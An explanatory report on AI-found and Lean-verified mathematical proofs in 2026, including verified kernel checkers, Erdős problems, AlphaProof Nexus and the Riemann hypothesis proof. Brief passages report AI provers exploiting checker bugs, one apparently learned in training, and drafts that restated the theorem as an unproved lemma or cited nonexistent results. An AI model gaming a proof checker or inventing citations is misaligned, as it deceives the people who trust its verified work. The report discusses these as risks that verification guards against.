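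Paulson's point about the size of the kernel is harder to answer, since the Collatz bug was in one of the complicated features he objects to. De Moura correctly calls it an implementation error and not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory, but a smaller kernel has fewer places for such errors. Lean's developers have since begun to simplify the kernel's logic, and one of them, Joachim Breitner, showed in August that much of the built-in machinery can be constructed from simpler parts. His tool, described in *Riemann con leche* (2026), builds any inductive type in Lean from five basic ones and proves that the result follows the expected rules. This is close to the laborious method that Paulson prefers.

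### Checkers with their own proof of correctness

Adding checkers reduces the risk that they all share the same bug. Lean Kernel Arena tests checkers on valid proofs, invalid proofs and unusual cases, and ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they wrongly accept. By December 2026 it listed 36 checkers. But tests can only reveal errors that somebody has thought to look for, so Breitner wanted a checker that was proven never to accept a false theorem.

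Breitner's first attempt, in late July, was a version of nanoda that justified every step with a small proof in set theory. With Claude's help he got it to handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use. Its successor, con-leche, avoids this extra work because a single proof covers everything the program will ever check. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

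The proof interprets each Lean type as a set and the type's terms as members of that set, with `False` as the empty set. It shows that everything con-leche accepts has such an interpretation, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False`, which would have to be a member of the empty set.

This guarantee depends on three assumptions, one of which is that the set theory used for the interpretation is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) explains that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is consistent together with the assumption that there are infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals". These are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations, and ZFC alone cannot prove that they exist. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system this strong cannot prove its own consistency, so every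 proof that Lean is consistent has to assume something that Lean cannot prove. Few mathematicians would worry about this assumption. Bresolin and Mamino also prove that Lean and this extended version of ZFC agree on every statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, including Fermat's Last Theorem and the Collatz conjecture.

Con-leche's proof also depends on the official kernel having checked it correctly. This is somewhat circular, since con-leche is meant to avoid relying on that kernel. But a kernel bug would matter here only if con-leche's proof triggered it, and most kernel bugs found in 2026 required very unusual input.

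The last assumption is that Lean's compiler and runtime work correctly. The compiler turns con-leche into a working program, and the runtime supports it while it runs. To reduce the risk of an error in either, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used a verification tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking method. An error in Lean's compiler is unlikely to exist in Rust's as well, so a proof that passes both programs is much safer than one that passes only one.

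Since version 4.35.0, Lean has included a command, `lake check --paranoid`, that rechecks a whole project with the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. In November, the Lean community used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

All this work guards against AI agents exploiting bugs in Lean, but Breitner writes that he knows of none that tried to unless someone had explicitly asked them to, only of "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky. He works on Lean's kernel, so he is well placed to judge, but a successful exploit might go unnoticed. Training can also unintentionally teach a model to exploit a bug, as seems to have happened with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and `apply?`, although that bug was outside the kernel.

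### Who runs the checks?

The largest AI-written proofs are the hardest to check independently. De Moura says the current method of exporting a project to external kernels does not scale to developments as large as Anthropic's Fermat proof. Another Lean project, on a theorem in information theory, already has more than 50 million lines, and some proposals are for future libraries of more than a billion.

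Most readers will never run any of these tests themselves. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He does not consider himself to know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. Anyone with the code and a suitable computer can repeat the check on a Lean proof, but this is an advantage over an expert's word only if somebody does so. In mid-November, Buzzard wrote that for many papers in the October release, nobody had yet systematically run all four tests, although he had no reason to expect any to fail.

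## Has AI proved theorems that no one had proved before?

AI systems proved hundreds of new theorems in 2026, including answers to some famous open questions. Some of these systems wrote Lean code from the start and used Lean's errors to decide what to try next. Others found an argument in ordinary language, then translated it into Lean to check it. Only the first approach shows that a system can discover mathematics by writing formal proofs.

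### Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom's website lists more than 1,200 problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. Many have short statements that are easy to write in Lean, so AI developers often use them as tests. But a problem listed as "open" on the website may already have been solved. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts that OpenAI faced a backlash in October 2025 after some of its researchers promoted mathematical breakthroughs by GPT-5. The model had found existing solutions in papers that the website had missed.

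In January 2026 Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, solved Erdős problem 728, about when one product of factorials divides another. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls this the first recognized case of an AI system autonomously solving an Erdős problem with no known earlier solution. The wording on the Erdős Problems website was vague, so people first had to decide what Erdős had meant. Aristotle then produced a Lean proof from a response by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. A contributor known as KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, found none for this one.

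Systems that worked only in ordinary language were much less reliable at that point. Google DeepMind tried its agent Aletheia on the Erdős problems and had 200 of its candidate solutions graded. Zhang and colleagues note that only 13 of these (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct". Google DeepMind reported that Aletheia had solved four problems autonomously in December 2025.

### AlphaProof Nexus

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (May 2026), Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues described AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs in Lean. They ran it on all 353 Erdős problems that had Lean statements at the time. It solved nine (2.5%), including two parts of a problem from 1970.

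1. A person supplies a Lean file with `sorry` in place of the proof and marks the parts that the system may change.
2. Several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro edit draft proofs and read Lean's errors after each turn.
3. When a draft has a gap, Gemini can send it to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure.
4. A cheaper Gemini model compares unfinished drafts and rates them, and the ratings decide which drafts to develop further. Lean alone can't do this, because it only reports whether a proof is complete.
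5. The search ends when a draft contains no `sorry` and a validator confirms that the theorem has not changed.

Problem 125 shows the process at work. Let A be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. Add every member of A to every member of B. Do the sums always make up at least some fixed share of the numbers up to N, however large N becomes? The formal statement, simplified here, leaves the answer open:

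```lean
theorem erdos_125 :
    answer(default) ↔ 0 < (A + B).lowerDensity := by sorry
```

Gemini replaced `default` with `False`. AlphaProof then proved three of the four claims in Gemini's outline but failed on the main one. Gemini split that claim into smaller lemmas, and AlphaProof proved them all. The argument depends on powers of 3 that are close to powers of 4, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The largest member of A below 243 is 121, and the largest member of B below 256 is 85, so no sum of a member of A and a member of B lies between 207 and 242. Similar gaps appear at larger scales, and the proof combines them to show that the share repeatedly falls towards zero.

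People still had to interpret the problems. AlphaProof Nexus first proved versions of problem 125 and part of problem 741 that used the wrong notion of density. After the researchers corrected the statements, it solved the corrected versions too.

The average cost of a solution was a few hundred dollars, but this excludes the money spent on the 344 failures. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined a sample of the failures and found that the system often put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem. Telling it not to do this didn't help. Some drafts also relied on "established results" that do not exist. Lean kept all these drafts from counting as proofs.

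The researchers then tried a much simpler agent, which ran Gemini and Lean in a loop without AlphaProof or ratings, on the nine solved problems. It solved all nine, while AlphaProof alone solved none. The full system cost two to five times less than the simple agent on two of the six problems they compared in detail, but about twice as much on the other four. The comparison favours the full system in one respect, because it includes only problems that the full system had already solved, and the simple agent might have solved others.

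AlphaProof Nexus also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Gemini had translated the conjectures into Lean, and the agent had to prove that each formal definition gave the right first few terms, to catch mistranslations. In optimization, the researchers let the agent choose a parameter of an algorithm and prove how fast the algorithm converges. The agent found a choice that improved the known guarantee.

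The agent first solved a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, but Green clarified that he had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample, people stated it in Lean, and the agent proved that it worked.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly 1 apart if you place n points on a flat surface. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture about the answer.

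A row of n points gives n − 1 pairs at distance 1, and a square grid gives about 2n. Rescaling the grid gives more. On a grid with whole-number coordinates, a point away from the edge has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4². If you shrink the grid by a factor of 5, these distances become 1, which gives about 6n pairs. Erdős used distances that arise in many more ways. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and specifically that the maximum is n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to 0 as n grows.

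The model constructed arrangements of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs at distance 1, for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. Points on the square grid correspond to numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce more differences of length 1.

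OpenAI had chosen the problem as part of a collection of Erdős problems for testing the model. The company describes the model as general-purpose, with no special framework for searching for proofs. Outside mathematicians, rather than Lean, checked the argument and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

Mathematicians describe the model's contribution in different ways. A column from the Mathematical Association of America attributes the success to assuming that Erdős was wrong and persistently applying known approaches. The number theorist Arul Shankar credits AI models with "original ingenious ideas". The two views are compatible, since number theorists knew the tools well but had not expected them to help with this question.

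### More zeros on the critical line

The Riemann hypothesis is about the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. It says that all the zeros that matter for the distribution of primes lie on one vertical line, the critical line. By the summer of 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line. In August, Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and all failed. Sumner told it to try again, and over the next day and a half Claude coordinated about 60 subagents. Two developed the key ideas, 13 contributed to them, 30 tried to find new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write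 the paper. Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going".

Claude combined recent work by several mathematicians with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. It used a quadratic form in which zeros on the line produce positive directions and zeros off the line produce negative ones. It then used two averages to get a lower bound on the number of directions that matter. The simplest bound of this kind is that if r numbers have sum T and their squares have sum S, then r is at least T²/S. For example, if some numbers have sum 6 and their squares have sum 12, there must be at least three of them.

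Claude's subagents could depart from the plan they were given. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is a transcript of a subagent that worked for three and a half hours on an idea from the Claude agent in charge. The subagent found that the suggested route did not work, then used the same mathematical object in a different way to reach an important intermediate result.

The paper lists Claude (2026) as its author and states that Sumner "posed the problem and guided the investigation". Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it. Claude had searched 54 papers to check that the result was new, but a later version of Anthropic's post adds a credit to another mathematician, Aryan, for earlier work. While Alpöge and Furman examined the argument, Claude and another employee formalized it in Lean,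 and comparator accepted the proof.

### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

One of the seven Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth fluid flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution, with its results fully stated and proved in Lean.

Hours earlier Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had posted about his own progress with Alpöge and his interactions with OpenAI. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the pair were building on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster said they had Lean proofs of the three results they had made public. They held back a fourth, about a version of the equations with weaker friction, because its Lean verification was unfinished.

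Buckmaster and Alpöge's claim to credit rests on the approach, because people had already found a promising route before OpenAI announced its proof. OpenAI's claim rests on having published a complete proof of the prize problem, when Buckmaster had announced progress towards one. One reader of Fortnow's post alleged that OpenAI picked the problem because it had heard people were close to solving it, and another urged mathematicians to stop giving their ideas to companies' models. These comments are anonymous, so they are poor evidence of what OpenAI knew or used.

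Fortnow observes that both sides were using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. This can help show who had a finished proof first, but not where the ideas came from, which is what the dispute is mainly about. It is also unclear from the published proofs whether OpenAI's system searched in Lean, since Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean proof and the written proof do not correspond.

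### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers containing 372 results, with some results spread over several papers. It soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, so some reports count 719. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried.

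According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said almost all of the results came from a single agent given a single prompt. But OpenAI released the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't check how much help the model had with the rest. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the average cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

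The most celebrated result, which required more than the standard procedure, concerns the Riemann hypothesis. The zeros it covers were known to have real parts between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that all those real parts equal 1/2. The new proof shows that none is above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. Earlier mathematicians had excluded only an ever-narrowing sliver. Alex Kontorovich told the New York Times, in an article republished as The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), that a person who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked".

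Another paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known the corresponding fact for whole numbers since 1970. The paper's proof depends on two other new results in the release, so an error in either could undermine it.

OpenAI said it had formalized 300 main results, or about 42% of the 719 remaining papers according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Buzzard writes in the Xena Project post that around 45% have some Lean code. Some of that code omits the paper's main result, so only about 250 papers, or 35%, have a formal statement of their main theorem. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. Leech and colleagues also counted 14 papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

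Many mathematicians were impressed and alarmed. They told reporters the release was "overwhelming" and "surreal", and worried about peer review and the value of a graduate education. The number theorist Frank Calegari said the result about the zeta function was very strong, and that nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. A proof of the hypothesis itself followed in November, and the next section covers it.

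Shortly after that, Anthropic and OpenAI released Lean-verified proofs of the same 1979 conjecture within hours of each other. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that the conjecture concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is calculated like the determinant but with only plus signs. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The proofs show that the permanent of a large matrix is much harder to compute than its determinant. Many experts had seen such a proof as a step towards solving the P versus NP problem, which remains open.

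### The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

On 2 December Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of a 1984 conjecture by Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. For example, if you allow numbers of the form a + b√−5, then 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). A finite group called the class group measures how badly unique factorization fails.

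The conjecture predicts how often class groups of various shapes occur. This case counts each element that gives the identity when you combine five copies of it. The identity is always one such element, and the total is always a power of 5, such as 1, 5 or 25. By the theorem, the total averages exactly 2 over all imaginary quadratic fields, which are the number systems built from the square root of a negative number. If the total were always 1 or 5, a quarter of the groups would have five such elements.

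Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn proved the corresponding result for 3 in 1971, but mathematicians could not even show that the average for 5 was finite. 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) reports that Cogentic, a team of agents running an internal version of Gemini 4, first proved that this average grows no faster than a power of a logarithm, then that it stays bounded. After the researchers pushed for the exact value, Cogentic proved that it is 2.

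Its main trick was to track each element x together with y = 2x, writing the group operation as addition. The condition 5x = 0 then becomes two simpler ones, 2x = y and 2y = −x. (Since 2y = 4x, the second gives 5x = 0.) This made the problem resemble the solved case of 3 more closely, but Cogentic still needed methods from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages, to control the errors.

Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at Concordia University and a researcher at Google DeepMind, was the only human collaborator. 凤凰网 reports that he understood the central idea only after Cogentic had finished the proof. He then generalized it to all odd primes and gave the new framework back to the agents. They used it to prove, among other things, that 3 divides the size of the class group for a positive share of quadratic fields. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*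 (2026) reports that Pagano guided Cogentic even in the first discovery. The accounts agree that Cogentic found the proof and that Pagano directed at least some of the later work.

Cogentic translated the main theorems into Lean only after the written proofs were complete. Google DeepMind reports that Lean accepted the translations without extra axioms, but had not published the code as of 3 December.

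### Discovery in prose, checking in Lean

By the second half of 2026, the strongest systems usually found their proofs in ordinary language. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that OpenAI's model did this for ten results in August. The model found all ten solutions for about $2,000 in tokens, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then formalized the arguments.

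A model that writes proofs in ordinary language can cite any published theorem. A system that searches in Lean has to prove whatever Mathlib lacks, and may spend most of its effort on that before it can test whether the idea works. Tsoukalas and colleagues note that AlphaProof Nexus succeeded mainly in fields that Mathlib covers well. The proofs about unit distances and class groups used advanced theory from several fields. Searching in Lean can also run into technical limits. *h1* (2026), which describes a newer prover, reports that every attempt at Erdős problem 125 ended in a Lean timeout.

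The comparison is not a fair test of the two methods because AlphaProof Nexus ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the later discoveries came from newer and stronger models. A fair test would give one model the same open problems and budget, once with Lean available from the start and once without it.

Systems that write proofs in ordinary language also need another way to catch errors. Cogentic has one group of agents look for mistakes in each draft and another look for blind spots shared across drafts. Both must assume that every step is wrong until it is proved. Cogentic permanently records any lemma that survives, even if the rest of the draft fails. Lean provides a similar record with a far more reliable check, but only for mathematics that the system can already express in Lean.

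This leaves specialised provers with a narrower role than their developers may have hoped. AlphaProof solved none of the nine Erdős problems alone, but it helped by proving lemmas that Gemini had chosen. Provers can also formalise finished arguments, and Tsoukalas and colleagues suggest using formal verification to decide which AI-written proofs are worth a mathematician's time. Searching in Lean still makes sense for large collections of problems with short statements, because there would be too many failed attempts for experts to read.

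## How was the Riemann hypothesis proved, and what did the human do?

Levent Alpöge, one of the two Anthropic mathematicians who had presented Claude's August result on the zeta function, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. It came as a surprise. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no paper. The note isn't needed to check the proof, but it is the main evidence of how he and Claude found it.

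### What the hypothesis says about primes

Near a large number t, about one number in ln t is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, for example, about one number in 14 is prime. Adding up these proportions (strictly, integrating 1/ln t) gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to x. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error in this estimate is less than √x × ln x / (8π) for x above a few thousand.

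| Numbers up to | Primes | Estimate | Error | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,229 | 1,246 | 17 | 37 |
| 1,000,000 | 78,498 | 78,628 | 130 | 550 |
| 100,000,000 | 5,761,455 | 5,762,209 | 754 | 7,329 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 455,052,511 | 455,055,615 | 3,104 | 91,617 |

No table of this kind can prove the hypothesis, however far it goes, because a pattern can hold for every number checked and fail later. *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, on the website plusbeauxjours, gives an example. The estimate of the number of primes is too high in every case up to 10¹⁹, but mathematicians have proved that it becomes too low somewhere near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

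The zeta function connects this error to the zeros in the hypothesis. For a number s greater than 1, it is the sum 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains that the same function is also a product with one factor for each prime, because whole numbers factor uniquely into primes. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Each zero adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the wave from a zero with real part β grows roughly like x^β.

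The hypothesis is that β is always 1/2, apart from harmless "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. At x = 10¹², a wave from a zero with β = 1/2 is around a million in size, but with β = 3/4 it would be around a billion.

### The version that mathematicians could already prove

The hypothesis has a finite counterpart, which André Weil proved for curves in the 1940s and Pierre Deligne extended to higher dimensions in the 1970s. For example, the equation y² = x³ − x has seven solutions if x and y can only be numbers from 0 to 4 and the two sides only need to leave the same remainder on division by 5. For equations of this type with a prime p in place of 5, the number of solutions differs from p by at most 2√p. Here the difference is 2 and the limit is about 4.5. The square root plays the same role as the one in the limit on the prime count.

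In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary way to prove such limits, based on repeated roots. A polynomial of degree 4 has at most four roots. If every root is a double root, as in (x − 1)²(x − 2)², it has at most two different ones. Stepanov constructed a polynomial for which every solution of the equation is a root repeated many times. The number of solutions is then at most the polynomial's degree divided by the number of repeats, or multiplicity.

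A repeated root of a polynomial is also a root of its derivative, so the derivative can be used to find it. Whole numbers have no derivative that can be used this way, which had kept mathematicians from applying Stepanov's method to ordinary primes.

### Two ideas and a chain of theta lifts

Alpöge says he had been trying to combine two ideas from a "toy setting", a simpler problem where he could see how they worked. The toy setting appears to be the finite version above, and his timeline suggests what the two ideas were.

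An OpenAI paper in the October release contained an argument based on a determinant, which Alpöge recognised as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, starts the timeline with OpenAI's announcement of the determinant on 6 October. So part of the approach seems to have come from another company's AI system, through a person who saw another use for it.

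The other was a very short new proof of Weil's and Deligne's theorems. Alpöge summarises the proof as qN = Mᵏ + R. Here M is the quantity he wants to limit, N comes from counting solutions of an equation, and R is a remainder that Fourier analysis can limit. The argument shows that qN and Mᵏ have opposite signs, so the size of R is the sum of their sizes. If qN were 3 and Mᵏ were −5, for example, R would be 8. Mᵏ therefore cannot be larger in size than R, and a limit on R is also a limit on M.

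Alpöge then guided the search for a similar situation with ordinary primes. He looked among automorphic forms, highly symmetric functions that include the modular forms used in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A theta lift is a standard way to turn an automorphic form for one symmetry group into one for another. The ideas from the toy setting suggested doing several lifts in a row, so that each would imitate one unit of multiplicity.

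He says that once they had reached multiplicity 2 and seen that more lifts would increase it, he knew they would succeed. But he was working outside his expertise, because he had never mastered automorphic forms on the larger groups involved.

For a sum over the prime powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand lifts when X is a million. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, calls the chain the decisive idea and says that Alpöge credits it to Claude. Alpöge's own wording differs slightly, since he says the toy setting led both of them to chains of lifts and credits Claude with the length, as one of "tens" of suggestions that left him in awe. He also writes that "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

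| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Alpöge starts from the determinant in OpenAI's release |
| 9 October | A result about divisibility on elliptic curves with extra symmetry |
| From 19 October | Work on carrying the sign argument over to automorphic forms |
| 20 October | A switch to the sum over prime powers that the final proof uses |
| 16 November | Proof of the generalized hypothesis |
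| 20 November | Announcement |

Claude compiled this timeline by searching the earlier work. Alpöge warns that where Claude is the expert, he is paraphrasing its summaries and may have parts wrong. The dates are therefore more reliable than the descriptions of the later steps.

### How the finished argument works

The switch on 20 October was to the following function of a number y:

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y ln y + (1 + γ)y.

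The sum runs over the whole numbers n up to y. Λ(n) is ln p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. For y = 10, only 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 contribute. Their terms sum to 9.1145, so G(10) = 9.1145 − 23.0259 + 15.7722 = 1.8608.

If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) always stays within about 0.046 × √y of ln 2π, which is 1.8379. At y = 10, G(y) differs from ln 2π by 0.023, and the bound is 0.146.

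An online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the proof into one hard estimate and two steps that use well-understood methods.

1. The hard estimate shows that certain combinations of sums like G(y) never rise much above √y throughout some very long ranges, from Y to Y^(3/2), with Y as large as you like. This step uses the theta lifts.
2. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would add a wave that grows faster than √y. A wave goes up as well as down, so it would eventually break the limit. The combinations are chosen so that the contributions of such a zero cannot cancel out. No such zero can therefore exist.
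3. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs, so a zero with real part 0.3 would have a partner at 0.7. Step 2 has already excluded the partner, so every non-trivial zero has real part exactly 1/2.

An upper limit is enough for this argument, which is why a method like Stepanov's, which limits a count from above, was worth trying.

The outline is short, but the proof relies on an enormous amount of mathematics. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that it appears to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a set of theorems and conjectures that links problems about whole numbers to automorphic forms. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio described the proof as drawing on most of the number theory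 of the last 50 years.

### Who did what

The table applies the stages of research to Alpöge's account.

| Stage | Who did it | What the account leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Alpöge, who had planned since his student days to work on it | Little |
| Conjecturing the answer | Bernhard Riemann, in 1859 | Nothing |
| Finding an approach | Alpöge chose the two ideas and the setting; Claude suggested the length of the chain and many later steps | The prompts, the number of failed attempts, and how often Alpöge redirected Claude |
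| Proving | Both, with Claude well ahead near the end | The computing used, and how many of the steps Alpöge supplied |
| Checking | Alpöge and Claude wrote the Lean proof; outsiders checked it | How the two divided the work of formalization |
| Explaining | Unfinished; Alpöge plans a proper paper and talks | How much of the argument he now understands |

According to Claude's August paper, Riemann called his conjecture "very probable" but left it unproved because he did not need it for the question he was studying.

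Claude helped find the approach in a field that Alpöge did not know well, so it clearly did more than fill in the details of a human plan. Alpöge also contributed to the mathematics. He recognised Stepanov's method in somebody else's determinant, found a way to combine it with the sign argument, and decided where to look for the same pattern among ordinary primes. Torres cites a Quanta article that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with the single prompts behind most of the October release, though the timeline of the proof itself covers less than six weeks.

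It is harder to say how much his guidance mattered. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), Persiflage, a number theorist's blog persona, calls Alpöge perhaps the best person at getting AI to prove new theorems, but doesn't know how much of this comes from skill and how much from access to better models and more computing power. Tao notes that Alpöge used an internal model, so outsiders could not simply have tried the same thing.

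In August, a non-mathematician gave Claude little more than encouragement, and the attempt fell far short of a proof. This suggests that expert guidance helped, but Anthropic may well have improved its model by October, and OpenAI had not yet published the determinant in August. To separate these causes, somebody would have to give the November model the problem without Alpöge's ideas.

The account also comes from one participant, who works for the company that made Claude. Maier points out that Alpöge announced the proof a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Alpöge says the cynical explanation of the timing is false. The source of the account and the timing of the announcement are both reasons to want the prompts and logs before relying on his description of what Claude did alone, though neither affects the proof.

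Some mathematicians objected to how Alpöge released the proof. Brian Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof the author did not fully understand. Persiflage disagrees, arguing that a proof can now exist without its author understanding it, and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away.

Conrad's objection would be stronger for an ordinary paper, where readers rely partly on the author having understood each step, but here they could check the result without trusting Alpöge. Persiflage also compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book containing the proof in a vast library and takes it off the shelf, but later agreed with a reader that this makes him sound too passive.

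Alessandro Masullo, a former student of Conrad's, has written a separate 940-page draft proof without AI. By his own account it is far from ready, and readers using AI models have reported problems in it.

### Checking 17 million lines

According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, the release contains 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 Lean files. A reader needs only two of these files to learn what the release proves. One defines four generalized statements, and the other proves them and the Riemann hypothesis by citing theorems from the rest of the code.

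Alpöge did not have to write the formal statement of the hypothesis, because Mathlib already had one that experts had reviewed. With its conditions rearranged and its variables renamed, it amounts to this:

```lean
def RH : Prop :=
  ∀ z : ℂ, riemannZeta z = 0 → z ≠ 1 →
    (¬ ∃ k : ℕ, z = -2 * (k + 1)) → z.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number z, and z is neither 1 nor a trivial zero, then the real part of z is 1/2. The trivial zeros are −2 when k is 0, −4 when k is 1, and so on. The condition z ≠ 1 excludes the one point where the zeta function is undefined in ordinary mathematics, though Lean assigns it a value there.

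Volunteers put all five statements in a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a similar tool in con-leche both confirmed that the release proves exactly these statements.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records the checks made on the first day. The code compiled without errors, and the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He then ran several checkers:

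| Checker | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel, file by file | Accepted all 175,187 files | About an hour and a half |
| nanoda | Accepted the exported proof | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche | Accepted the exported proof | 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted all files, five of them only after he raised a limit on computation | Not given |

The versions of con-leche and con-ron supplied with Lean 4.36.0 did not check the proof because it contains a kind of definition they did not yet support. Newer versions of both accepted it.

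The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof and reported that it met all four of Buzzard's tests. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code. Maier notes that some of the slowest checks, including the last part of the official comparator run, were still running on the morning of 22 November.

The four generalized theorems concern Dirichlet L-functions, which are functions related to the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, … Mathematicians often use "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for broader families of functions too, and the Lean proof does not cover those.

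### A version 200 times shorter

The original code is almost unreadable and has hardly any comments. Volunteers tried to shorten it, but Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that deleting everything the final theorems did not use removed only about 8% of the code, and that the trimmed version never compiled. The volunteers learned that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the release. The rest builds the tools for it, many of them established theories that Mathlib lacked.

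Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau of Anthropic posted a complete rewrite, which he had produced with colleagues and Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, not counting comments and blank lines, and a second edition has about 300,000 and includes explanations and a guide to the code. The compact edition takes one to two hours to build on a machine with 12 processor cores, if Mathlib is already compiled. The original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud server.

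Both versions prove the same five theorems from the same library, so most of the original's length came from how it was written rather than the mathematics it needed. The compact proof is 76,000 lines long, less than a sixth the length of the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, although Sernau's team wrote the compact proof to be as short as possible. Alpöge had predicted that the argument would become massively simpler, "likely immediately".

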